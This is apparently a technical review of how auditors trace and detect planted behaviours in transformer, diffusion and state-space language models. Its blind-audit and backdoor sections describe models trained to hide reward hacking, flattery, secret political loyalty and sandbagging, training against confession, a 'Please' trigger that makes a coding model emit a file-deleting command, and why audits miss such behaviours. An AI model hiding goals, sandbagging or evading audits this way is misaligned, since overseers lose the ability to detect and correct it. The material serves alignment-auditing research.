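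None of these steps uses the model. The input is a string, so it doesn't matter whether attention, a recurrent state or a series of denoising steps produced it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues say that OLMoTrace works for any language model whose full training data the provider can access. A different tokenizer is only a small obstacle, because the tool converts each reply into the index's own tokens before searching.

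However, a match does not establish a cause, because the phrase may be common or the behaviour may come from documents that share no wording with the reply.

### What defeats exact search

The most common obstacle is that the training data is not public. For this reason, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) could not test what LLaDA had memorised from its pretraining in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They fine-tuned the model on a known set of emails instead.

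According to *MDPO* (2025), Dream's developers started from Qwen 2.5, a left-to-right model trained on 18 trillion tokens, and added diffusion training on 580 billion tokens. Searching only the diffusion-stage data would cover about 3% of the tokens used in the two stages. An auditor of any model converted from an older one also needs the older model's corpus.

Rewording also breaks a match, whatever the model's architecture. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a long match into short pieces that many files share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source.

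Exact search may also return fewer matches for diffusion models because they seem to reproduce less text verbatim. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data and then on the emails. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address and counted how many of 3,000 addresses it had at least an even chance of reproducing within 10,000 attempts. The count was 213 for the left-to-right model. For the diffusion model, it was 16 when the model filled in one token at a time and zero when it filled in the whole address at once. Part of the gap may come from the test, since left-to-right models are trained to continue a prefix. Still, an auditor who finds few matches for a diffusion model cannot conclude that the training data had little effect.

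Exact matches are rare in images and audio. Two photographs of the same bridge share almost no pixel values, and a generated picture of it will differ from both, so an auditor has to search by similarity. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, compare small patches of a generated image with patches of the training images, without access to the model. They report results close to those of gradient-based methods. Captions and transcripts can still be searched as text.

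If an agent learned a fact after training, searching the training corpus won't show where the fact came from. Suppose an agent recommends a supplier because a user praised it and the agent saved a note. A corpus search will find nothing, or it will find an old web page about the supplier that didn't influence the recommendation. The auditor needs to search the agent's notes, which are far smaller than the corpus. But if the agent rewrites its notes, the original wording may be lost unless the software keeps old versions.

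### How influence functions work

Attribution addresses a counterfactual: how would this output change if a given training example had been absent? The direct method is to retrain the model without the example, but *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) points out that doing this for every example is prohibitively expensive. An influence function estimates the answer from the finished model:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

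- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $z$ for a training example and $z_{\text{test}}$ for the output under investigation.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example.
- $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist a change of the weights in each direction.
- $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the direction and rate at which the trained weights would shift if $z$ counted slightly more in training.
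- $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})$ converts that shift into a change in the loss on the output.

A negative value means that extra weight on $z$ would have made the output more likely. To estimate the effect of removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples, the auditor reverses the sign of the value and divides by $n$, as described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026).

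In a one-weight example, the model always predicts the number $\theta$, its loss is half the squared error, and its training data are 1, 2 and 6. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For a test value of 0, the test gradient is 3. The gradient for the training example 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so its influence is $-(3)(1)(-3) = 9$. With three training examples, removing the 6 should therefore change the test loss by $-9/3 = -3$. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives $\theta = 1.5$, and the test loss falls from 4.5 to 1.125, a change of $-3.375$. The estimate is close but not exact because the formula extrapolates from a very small change.

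The formula also uses only the final weights. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues that it therefore cannot distinguish an example's effect in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning. Auditors often want to make this distinction because it shows which stage of training to fix.

### Approximations that depend on the type of layer

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody computes it in full. Gradient-similarity methods leave it out and take the inner product of the loss gradients for the training example $z$ and the test example. As *ClusterUCB* (2025) explains, this approximates how much one training step on $z$ would lower the loss on the test example. This method needs no special rule for any layer type, so it should run on a recurrent model as it does on a transformer.

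Kronecker factoring keeps an approximate Hessian, but it depends on the layer's form. When a layer multiplies an input $a$ by a weight matrix, the gradient for one token is the product of $a$ and the output gradient $\delta$. The method therefore replaces the layer's block of the Hessian with two small matrices, the averages of $aa^{\top}$ and $\delta\delta^{\top}$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix, this reduces about 280 trillion entries to 34 million. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied a refined version, EK-FAC, to four transformer language models. One of them had 52 billion parameters, according to *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025).

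Most of Mamba's parameters are in matrices of this kind, which carry information into and out of each layer. The weights that set the decay of the recurrent state and those of the short convolution take a different form, so an auditor would have to derive another approximation for them or leave them out.

Leaving weights out can reduce accuracy. In a test on a very small transformer, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports an accuracy score of 0.612 for EK-FAC on all layers and 0.523 on the feed-forward layers alone. The omitted attention weights were about a quarter of the total. Mamba's unusual weights are a much smaller share, but they determine what the model retains, so their number is a poor guide to how much accuracy an auditor would lose by omitting them.

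Some newer methods avoid layer-specific rules. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) samples many slightly different versions of the weights and measures whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) differentiates through the training run and treats the architecture as part of the learning algorithm. The method requires a fixed sequence of differentiable training updates. *MathaMAGICal* (2026), which also differentiates through training, finds that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe. Usually only the developer has the records these two methods need to repeat a training run.

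### Gradients from a loss averaged over random masks

With a left-to-right model, one pass forward and one back through a text gives the exact gradient of its loss. The loss of a diffusion language model is an average over random masks, and a text of 100 tokens has about $10^{30}$ of them. The auditor has to draw $K$ masks $m_1,\dots,m_K$ and average:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z, m_k)$$

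Here $\ell(z, m_k)$ is the loss on text $z$ under one mask. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) derives how much the choice of mask alone makes this loss vary. If each of $P$ tokens is masked with probability $t$ and token $i$ has an average loss of $\mu_i$, the masks contribute a variance of

$$\frac{1-t}{P^2\,t}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\mu_i^2.$$

If 100 tokens each have a loss of exactly 2 when masked, and half of them are masked on average, the loss estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 around the true value of 2. If a tenth are masked on average, the standard deviation is 0.6. Averaging over $K$ masks divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{K}$, so reducing it from 0.6 to 0.06 takes 100 masks. The same calculation holds for each component of the gradient.

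An influence score needs such an estimate for the output and for every candidate training example, and the Hessian is also an average over masks. With too few masks, a training text can rank first by chance. Less noisy gradients should give more stable rankings in diffusion models, according to *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026). Luo and colleagues used 1,024 mask patterns per text just to estimate a single recovery probability, which is much simpler than a gradient.

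The auditor must also decide which masks to use for the output. Random masks match the training loss and show which examples made the finished text likely. The partly masked states that the model passed through would show which examples led it to write the text in that order. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* notes that a training example's relevance can change between denoising steps, so the two choices may rank examples differently.

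### Attribution studies on other designs

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed influence functions for a diffusion language model. The closest work is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trace the outputs of Steerling-8B, a diffusion model that generates text block by block. They judged the inverse Hessian intractable at their scale, so they retrieved similar training text instead. A separate embedding model turned the corpus into about 11 billion vectors, one per passage. To trace an output, they ran it through Steerling, averaged the model's internal vectors, and used a small trained network to convert the average into the embedding model's format. The tool then returned the passages with the nearest vectors.

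Madsen and colleagues tested the index with 1,000 passages taken from it, and the original was among the top ten results for 96.8% of them. This measures how well the compressed index finds a passage it is known to contain, not whether the retrieved passages influenced the output. They call their method a proxy for influence rather than a causal account. An auditor could use it to find training text on the same subject as a suspicious reply, including text that exact search would miss because the wording differs.

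Gradient-based attribution is more developed for diffusion models that generate images and other media. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) combine gradient similarity with Kronecker factoring. They then train a second network to reproduce the resulting rankings from the diffusion model's activations, so tracing a new output does not require gradients. The diffusion variants they name add continuous noise to data rather than masking tokens. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) describes an unlearning-based method that does not depend on a particular architecture or data type. It might therefore work on text, but that would need to be tested separately.

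For models that accept images and reply in text, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder trained on both images and text to link training examples to particular phrases and image regions. Adding the image can substantially change which training examples the method identifies. An auditor who traced only the text of a conversation might therefore identify the wrong sources for a reply that depended on an image.

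Evidence is scarcest for state-space models. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) attributes the predictions of VMamba, a state-space image classifier, to regions of the input image, not to training examples. There appears to be no published test of training-data attribution on a state-space language model. Researchers could run one at small scale by training a small Mamba and a transformer on the same data, retraining each without selected examples, and comparing the resulting changes in behaviour with those the attribution method predicted.

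## Blind tests on models with planted behaviours

Blind tests measure how well an auditing tool works once it runs, by counting how often an auditor using it identifies a planted behaviour without being told what it is. The main blind tests have used standard transformers, so their implications for other architectures depend on which tools succeeded and why.

### From human teams to automated investigators

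The design comes from an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a model the objective of reward hacking (earning high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend), then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces the teams with an AI investigator that could chat with the target, analyse training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigator solved the game in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning.

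These rates may be too high, since Anthropic had also used the game to develop the investigator. A game with one target also can't show whether a tool would work on others.

### How AuditBench plants and hides behaviours

For AuditBench, published in February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, a standard transformer. Each target plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Flattery appears in almost every reply. Other behaviours depend on context. For example, one target gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

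The team planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trains on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trains on 40,000 invented documents about itself (PRISM-4), such as accounts of evaluations in which researchers observed the behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported confession rates of about 9% for transcript-trained models and 51% for document-trained ones. To lower these rates, they used an automated attacker to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the replies without them, and trained the models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the rewritten replies. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and reduced the rates to about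 1% and 2%. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gives 56 targets.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It is told that the target has a planted behaviour but not which one. By default, it can set system prompts and hold conversations with the target. Each other configuration adds one tool or set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, the investigator submits ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. With 16 runs for each target, each of the 13 configurations gets 896 runs.

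This scoring is lenient because the investigator has ten guesses and never has to recognise a harmless model, since every target has a planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, in which auditors looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. They received five models, three of them benign but trained to have distracting quirks. They flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so they classified only one model correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly. The sandbaggers were also versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

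### Success rates by tool

The table gives AuditBench success rates across all 56 targets. "Scaffolded" means that another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the tool, runs them all on the target and returns the results to the investigator.

| Added to the investigator's chat access | Access required | Success rate | Difference from chat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Generation control | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
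| Scaffolded user-turn sampling | Generation control | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Generation control | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| Nothing | Text only | 35.5% | – |
| Summaries of Petri audits | Mostly text | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

The investigator's success depended heavily on how the team had trained the target. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with supervised training against confession, but in only 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models with KTO. This 29-point gap is larger than the gain from adding the best tool to chat.

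White-box tools did best on the easier models. In the original results for document-trained models with supervised training against confession, activation oracles were the most effective white-box tool, beating chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. One of these models expresses scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turns to specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. It also found the behaviour in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and in 15 with scaffolded text completion, so looking inside the model offered no advantage here over controlling how it generated text.

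This example may also overstate how well the tools work, because its target was one of the 12, out of 56, that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop them.

White-box tools helped less on models trained on transcripts and on models trained with KTO. On models trained with both, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The black-box tools also lost their advantage on these models. An auditor who found no benefit from these tools on a new architecture would therefore have to distinguish between at least two possible causes, the architecture and the way the behaviour was planted.

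### Evidence that the investigator fails to use

Running the investigator is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool on its own. In one test, a model read all of a tool's outputs and guessed the behaviour. In another, a judge was told the behaviour and checked whether individual outputs pointed towards it. Some tools that did well in these tests failed to help the investigator, a difference the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

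In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the investigator never called the tool. It succeeded in only about 15% of runs with the unscaffolded version on the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed. When the investigator could prefill the target's replies, it often supplied words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

A tool could also distract investigators from better methods. Investigators that had read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of those that had read the summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours. Honesty steering often made targets claim to have faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed these false leads.

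Relevant evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis either. One target writes code that passes particular test cases without solving the problem. One of its SAE features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, was related to this behaviour, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

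An audit's success rate depends on both the quality of the tool and the skill of the investigator, so it doesn't measure the tool's portability alone. If an SAE on a recurrent model yields features as informative as those from a transformer, but with less familiar descriptions, the audit could fail even though the SAE carried over well. Testing the SAE on its own would show that it had.

### Why the best tools may not carry over

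Sheshadri and colleagues class the three most successful tools as black-box, but all three control how the model generates text. Their advantage over ordinary chat could therefore change in systems that generate text differently.

Text completion was particularly effective on document-trained models, which is consistent with their training on raw text. User-turn sampling worked on the model that favours Anthropic researchers because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both of which had undergone supervised training against confession. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

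In both cases, the target produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. A recurrent model also generates from left to right and can do the same, so the tools should work on it if it has learned the behaviour equally well. They are less certain to work on diffusion models, because the one that Luo and colleagues tested reproduced much less of its training data verbatim. An auditor needs only the gist of the fine-tuning data, so the effect on audits may be smaller, but the result is still a reason to expect text completion and user-turn sampling to expose less in diffusion models.

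Part of the advantage probably does not come from generation control. Without scaffolding, prefilling did no better than chat alone, and user-turn sampling brought only a modest gain. Scaffolding supplied many varied inputs at once, which could also help in ordinary conversation. AuditBench has no configuration that scaffolds plain chat, so its results cannot separate the effect of varied inputs from that of generation control. If most of the benefit came from varied inputs, auditors could keep it on any system that accepts messages. Testing scaffolded chat on the existing targets would settle this without a new architecture.

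The ranking also comes from a single base model, since Sheshadri and colleagues' audit success rates are for the Llama targets. They also planted the same behaviours in Qwen 3 14B, another standard transformer, and checked that the resulting models showed the behaviours and rarely confessed to them.

These tools can also miss other planted behaviours, even on ordinary transformers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme actions in favour of a particular politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met its conditions and almost never elsewhere. Direct questions, two kinds of prefill, raw completion and user-turn sampling all failed to detect it unless the auditor knew the politician's name. Even with the name, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts on any model.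 These tests used ten handwritten prompts per technique and no scaffolding, so their rates are not comparable with AuditBench's. They still show that generation control does not reliably expose a behaviour with a narrow trigger.

### The nearest tests on other designs

No one seems to have published a blind audit of a state-space, hybrid, diffusion or multimodal model with planted behaviours. The closest studies plant a behaviour and then test a detection method, without asking an investigator to work out what the behaviour is.

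In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Adding the word "Please" to a prompt, for example, can make one of their coding models output a command that deletes files. They adapted seven existing detection methods to diffusion models and compared them with a new one, UNMASK. Across two kinds of attack and four models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of inputs containing a trigger while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The best of the adapted methods detected 54.8%.

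UNMASK masks each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes and how well the rest of the prompt predicts the missing word. A trigger tends to affect the answer strongly and be hard to predict from the words around it. An ordinary word such as "sort" in "Please sort this list" should also affect the answer strongly, but the rest of the sentence makes it fairly predictable. The method relies on the diffusion model's ability to fill in a word at any position, which a left-to-right model does not directly provide.

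These results come from a much easier task than a blind audit, because UNMASK receives inputs that already contain the trigger, while an auditor has to find an input that sets off the behaviour. The comparison also did not include a left-to-right model with the same backdoors, so the gap between 54.8% and 99.3% does not measure how much less effective the older methods are on diffusion models. The gap does suggest that a different order of generation can make new auditing tools possible as well as weaken old ones.

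In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) trained three multimodal models to take a fixed stance when an image contained a particular concept, such as a company logo or an ideological symbol. VISTA compares a model's replies with those of other models given the same input, and flags replies that are both unusually uniform and unlike the others. It detected the planted stances without access to the models' activations. Because the researchers already knew the stances, the test doesn't show whether an investigator who didn't know them would have chosen suitable images.

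### What a matched test would need

Researchers could test whether an auditing tool works beyond transformers by planting the same behaviour in two models that differ only in architecture and giving both to the same investigator. Much of the material for this test is available because Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's training data, investigator and scoring.

#### A comparable pair of models

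Two models from different developers usually differ in pretraining data, size and chat training as well as architecture. Dream and its left-to-right parent, Qwen 2.5, are a closer pair, but Dream's extra diffusion training changes more than the order of generation. Training both models from scratch on the same data, as Luo and colleagues did with 1.1-billion-parameter models, gives a cleaner comparison, although models that small may be too weak for a realistic audit. A state-space model and its transformer counterpart should also share their training data.

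Fine-tuning both models on the same data would not guarantee equally strong behaviours, so researchers would need to measure how often each model shows the behaviour, both where it should appear and where it shouldn't, and how often it confesses. KTO uses the probability of a whole reply, which a diffusion model can only estimate, so the same training against confession might be less effective on the diffusion model. This would make that model easier to audit for reasons unrelated to the tools.

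Models can also match in behaviour and still differ in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give the example of two models that show a planted behaviour at the same rate, but one repeats itself and can no longer hold an ordinary conversation. The logit lens reveals words related to the behaviour more often in the intact model. Across 19 models with planted behaviours, they found that the logit lens's success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test at 0.76. If fine-tuning damaged a recurrent model more than its transformer counterpart, the effects of that damage could be mistaken for a failure of the logit lens to carry over.

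They recommend checking general knowledge, conversation quality, and whether the model's reasoning and activations still resemble those of the original. Their method for repairing a damaged model is to mix its weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

At $q = 1$ the model keeps the full planted behaviour, and at $q = 0$ it is the original model. In a matched test, researchers could choose a different $q$ for each architecture so that both models show the behaviour equally often, then check that their other abilities have declined by about the same amount.

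Planting can also introduce faults by accident. In the first version of AuditBench, about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. As a result, some models continued past the end of their replies and invented the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In a matched test, a fault like this in only one of the models could distort the results for user-turn sampling, in which the target writes the user's next message.

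#### The same investigator and equally tuned tools

The investigator, its instructions, its token budget and the scoring should be identical for both models. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes such a comparison between models before and after a treatment meant to make hidden preferences easier to detect. The public AuditBench investigator ran 30 sessions on each model. A session counted as a success only if the investigator named the actual preference, such as a preference for owls, in its final report. This is stricter than counting a success when any of ten guesses is correct.

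The tools cannot be identical across architectures. Sheshadri and colleagues read SAE features at layer 50 of Llama, applied steering at layer 40, and chose filters and steering strengths by trying many values on their development targets. These settings have no direct equivalent in a model with a different number or kind of layers. Researchers would have to tune the tools separately for each architecture, putting equal effort into each and using behaviours that they then exclude from the test. For a diffusion model, they would also have to decide in advance how to adapt prefilling and text completion.

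The test should include both original models, without planted behaviours, to measure false alarms, which occurred in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. When they gave Petri the politician's name and the conditions for the behaviour, the smallest model without the planted behaviour produced loyal-looking replies in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the version trained to have it.

#### Measuring what was lost

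A tool's raw success rate on a new architecture would mix its usefulness with the difficulty of the target. Comparing the gain over chat alone removes some of that difficulty. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are success rates on the transformer and on the other model, the loss in transfer is

$$D = \big[s_A(\text{tool}) - s_A(\text{chat})\big] - \big[s_B(\text{tool}) - s_B(\text{chat})\big].$$

Scaffolded text completion gained 22.5 percentage points over chat on AuditBench. If the rates on a matched diffusion model were 30% with chat and 40% with scaffolded text completion, the gain would be 10 points, so 12.5 points would be lost in transfer.

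A small test could easily miss a loss of this size. With 16 runs on one target and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 12.5 points. $D$ combines four such rates, so its standard error is 25 points with a single pair of models. With 14 behaviours, each planted in both architectures, the standard error falls to 6.7 points, and a loss of 12.5 points would still be less than two standard errors from zero. With 56 pairs, the number of targets in AuditBench, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the loss would be clear.

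This calculation covers only the randomness between runs. Tools also differ in how well they suit each behaviour, so adding behaviours would improve the test more than repeating runs on the same few. Researchers could save effort by first testing each tool on its own in both architectures, then running the full investigator only with tools that produced usable evidence in at least one.

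## Experiments on state-space and hybrid models

Position-vector tools should run unchanged on a recurrent model's residual stream, while tools that depend on attention weights should need a substitute for those weights. Researchers have tested both predictions since 2024, mostly on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. They have also begun to build tools for the recurrent state, which the older tools do not read.

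### Lenses, steering and probes on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three tools developed for transformers on Mamba and on RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. They compared Mamba with BTLM, a transformer that is about the same size (3 billion parameters against Mamba's 2.8 billion) and was pretrained on the same data.

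The tuned lens worked on Mamba and RWKV without changes. As on transformers, its predictions improved steadily with depth and were better than the logit lens's at every layer. On Mamba's early layers, however, a lens returns the token the model has just received, which an auditor could mistake for a prediction. This happens because the Mamba models in this test use one matrix both to embed tokens and to convert the residual stream into logits, not because of the recurrence.

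For steering, Paulo and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice prompts about seven behaviours, including survival instinct, sycophancy and willingness to accept changes. The prompts in each pair differ only in the final answer letter. The steering direction is the average difference between the activations at the two letters.

Steering had moderate effects in both designs. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (hallucination), and it barely changed sycophancy in either. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV responded less than a Llama 2 model of the same size, but more consistently. These figures are best cases, because Paulo and colleagues reported the most responsive layer for each steering strength.

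Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of difference from this state and added it there. One addition can be enough, because the model uses the state to process later tokens. In one example, they took the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" and added it to RWKV's state once, just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs. RWKV wrote the story in French. Steering the stream and the state together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. This may be because changing the stream already changes what enters the state.

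The third experiment is the closest to an audit. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. They then trained linear probes on the residual stream, using only easy questions with Alice. On hard questions with Bob, the probes still picked out the correct answer, although the models' replies were wrong. They scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the results for BTLM were similar. Probes trained without labels did worse in both models. To train the successful probes, an auditor needs a set of questions that the model is known to answer truthfully, as they would for a transformer.

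### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied patching to Mamba-2.8b and to Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In one of their examples, the model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan played. They ran the same sentence with Pelé's name, which changes the answer to soccer, and copied single activations from the Jordan run into the Pelé run. The measure is how much of the original answer's probability returns:

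$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}} - p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

If "basketball" has a probability of 0.9 in the Jordan run, 0.1 in the Pelé run and 0.5 after patching, the effect is 0.5.

Across 400 facts, two places in Mamba's residual stream had large effects: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Earlier studies had found the same two places in transformers. The components inside the layers matched less closely. In Pythia, the feed-forward outputs matter at the subject's name but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that they retrieve the fact. Mamba has no separate feed-forward component, and none of the components Sharma and colleagues tested had a strong effect only at the subject's name.

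Fact editing is more complicated in Mamba than in a transformer, where it changes one feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a new answer. Each Mamba layer has three large matrices that could take that matrix's place. One feeds the convolution and recurrent state, another feeds a gate that scales the result, and the third writes the output to the residual stream. Sharma and colleagues tested all three in every layer on 2,000 invented facts. Edits to each matrix worked in a range of early and middle layers. The patching results had suggested editing the gate matrix, but edits there failed abruptly in some middle layers, and the output matrix worked best. The editing procedure therefore worked on Mamba, but the researchers had to search for the best place to apply it.

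A third test measured how well a linear map could approximate the model's retrieval of facts. For each of 26 relations, such as a person's sport, Sharma and colleagues estimated a single linear map from five examples and used it in place of the model's computation. The map reproduced more than half of the model's answers for 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia.

Attention knockout, which cuts a single link between two tokens, adapted worst of the tools. In Mamba, a convolution mixes neighbouring tokens and a nonlinear function transforms the mixture before it reaches the state, so it is hard to subtract one token's contribution from what a later token receives. Sharma and colleagues could only replace a token's input to the convolution with an average value, which hides that token from all later ones. Hiding the words that specify the relation reduced the probability of the correct answer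 by up to 50%. But when hiding a token changed the answer, they could not tell whether its information had reached the final token directly or through the tokens in between.

### A circuit in Mamba

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso looked for one in mamba-370m, which has 48 layers. The model had to complete prompts such as "Anna, Ben and Carla went to the market. Carla and Anna gave a book to", where the answer is "Ben".

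Three methods pointed to layer 39. Patching its input with activations from a prompt with a different name changed the answer, and so did setting its output to zero. The third test stopped every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time, choosing the most helpful at each step, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first.

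To see what layer 39 does, the researchers had to add patching points that a transformer does not have. Mamba's convolution combines each token with a few earlier ones, so they patched each offset separately. The offset of one token carried the names, so the layer puts "Anna" into its recurrent state at the comma after the name. They also patched the state position by position and found that it then carries the name to the end of the prompt.

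Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also control the answer by averaging the state's inputs for each name over many prompts, then subtracting one name's average and adding another's. This made the new name more likely than the original more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable between the first three names in a prompt but much less so between a name's first and second mention, so the layer represents a repeated name differently.

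Automated circuit discovery needed only a small change. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers contributes to the answer, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso modified it to keep a separate estimate for each token position. When they removed every connection from layer 39 except those at the final token, accuracy on the task fell from 85.2% to 83.8%.

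### Attention-like matrices

Researchers can make something like an attention map for Mamba by unrolling its recurrence and arranging the weights in a matrix with one row and one column per token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, compared such matrices from a 130-million-parameter Mamba with attention matrices from Pythia-160m. The two sets of matrices looked alike, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers.

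Part of the resemblance comes from how the weights were plotted. Mamba's weights can be negative, but Ali and colleagues took their absolute values and rescaled them before plotting. The plots therefore don't show whether an input pushes the output up or down, which an auditor may need to know.

A Mamba model also has far more matrices to read. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) explains that a Mamba layer produces one matrix per channel, while an attention head produces only one. The 130-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each, or 36,864 matrices in all. An auditor would probably average them, and positive and negative weights could then cancel out.

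The matrix for the recurrence also covers only what happens after the convolution. By then, layer 39 of mamba-370m has moved the information about each name forward by one token, so its matrix would emphasise the comma after "Anna" rather than "Anna". Someone reading it as an attention map would conclude that the model relies on punctuation.

*MambaLRP* (2024) instead uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from the score of the model's answer and passes it back through every component, dividing it among the inputs so that the total stays the same. Its explanations were more faithful to the model's predictions than those of other methods. It requires activations and gradients, so it works only with white-box access. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study of image classifiers, notes that few studies have thoroughly examined explanation methods for Mamba.

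The best evidence that the weights can describe a real mechanism comes from very small models. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, trained models on sequences of pairs. After "K 6 L 3 M 7 L", for example, the model should output "3". In a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates or decay, they showed mathematically how the model can do this:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s} x_s \,\langle x_{s-1}, x_t\rangle$$

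The model weights each earlier token $x_s$ in proportion to how well the token before it matches the current one. The current "L" matches the earlier "L", so the model returns the token that followed the earlier one. The convolution makes this possible by letting the layer store each token together with its predecessor. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could not explain the shift in mamba-370m, and this is one possible use for it.

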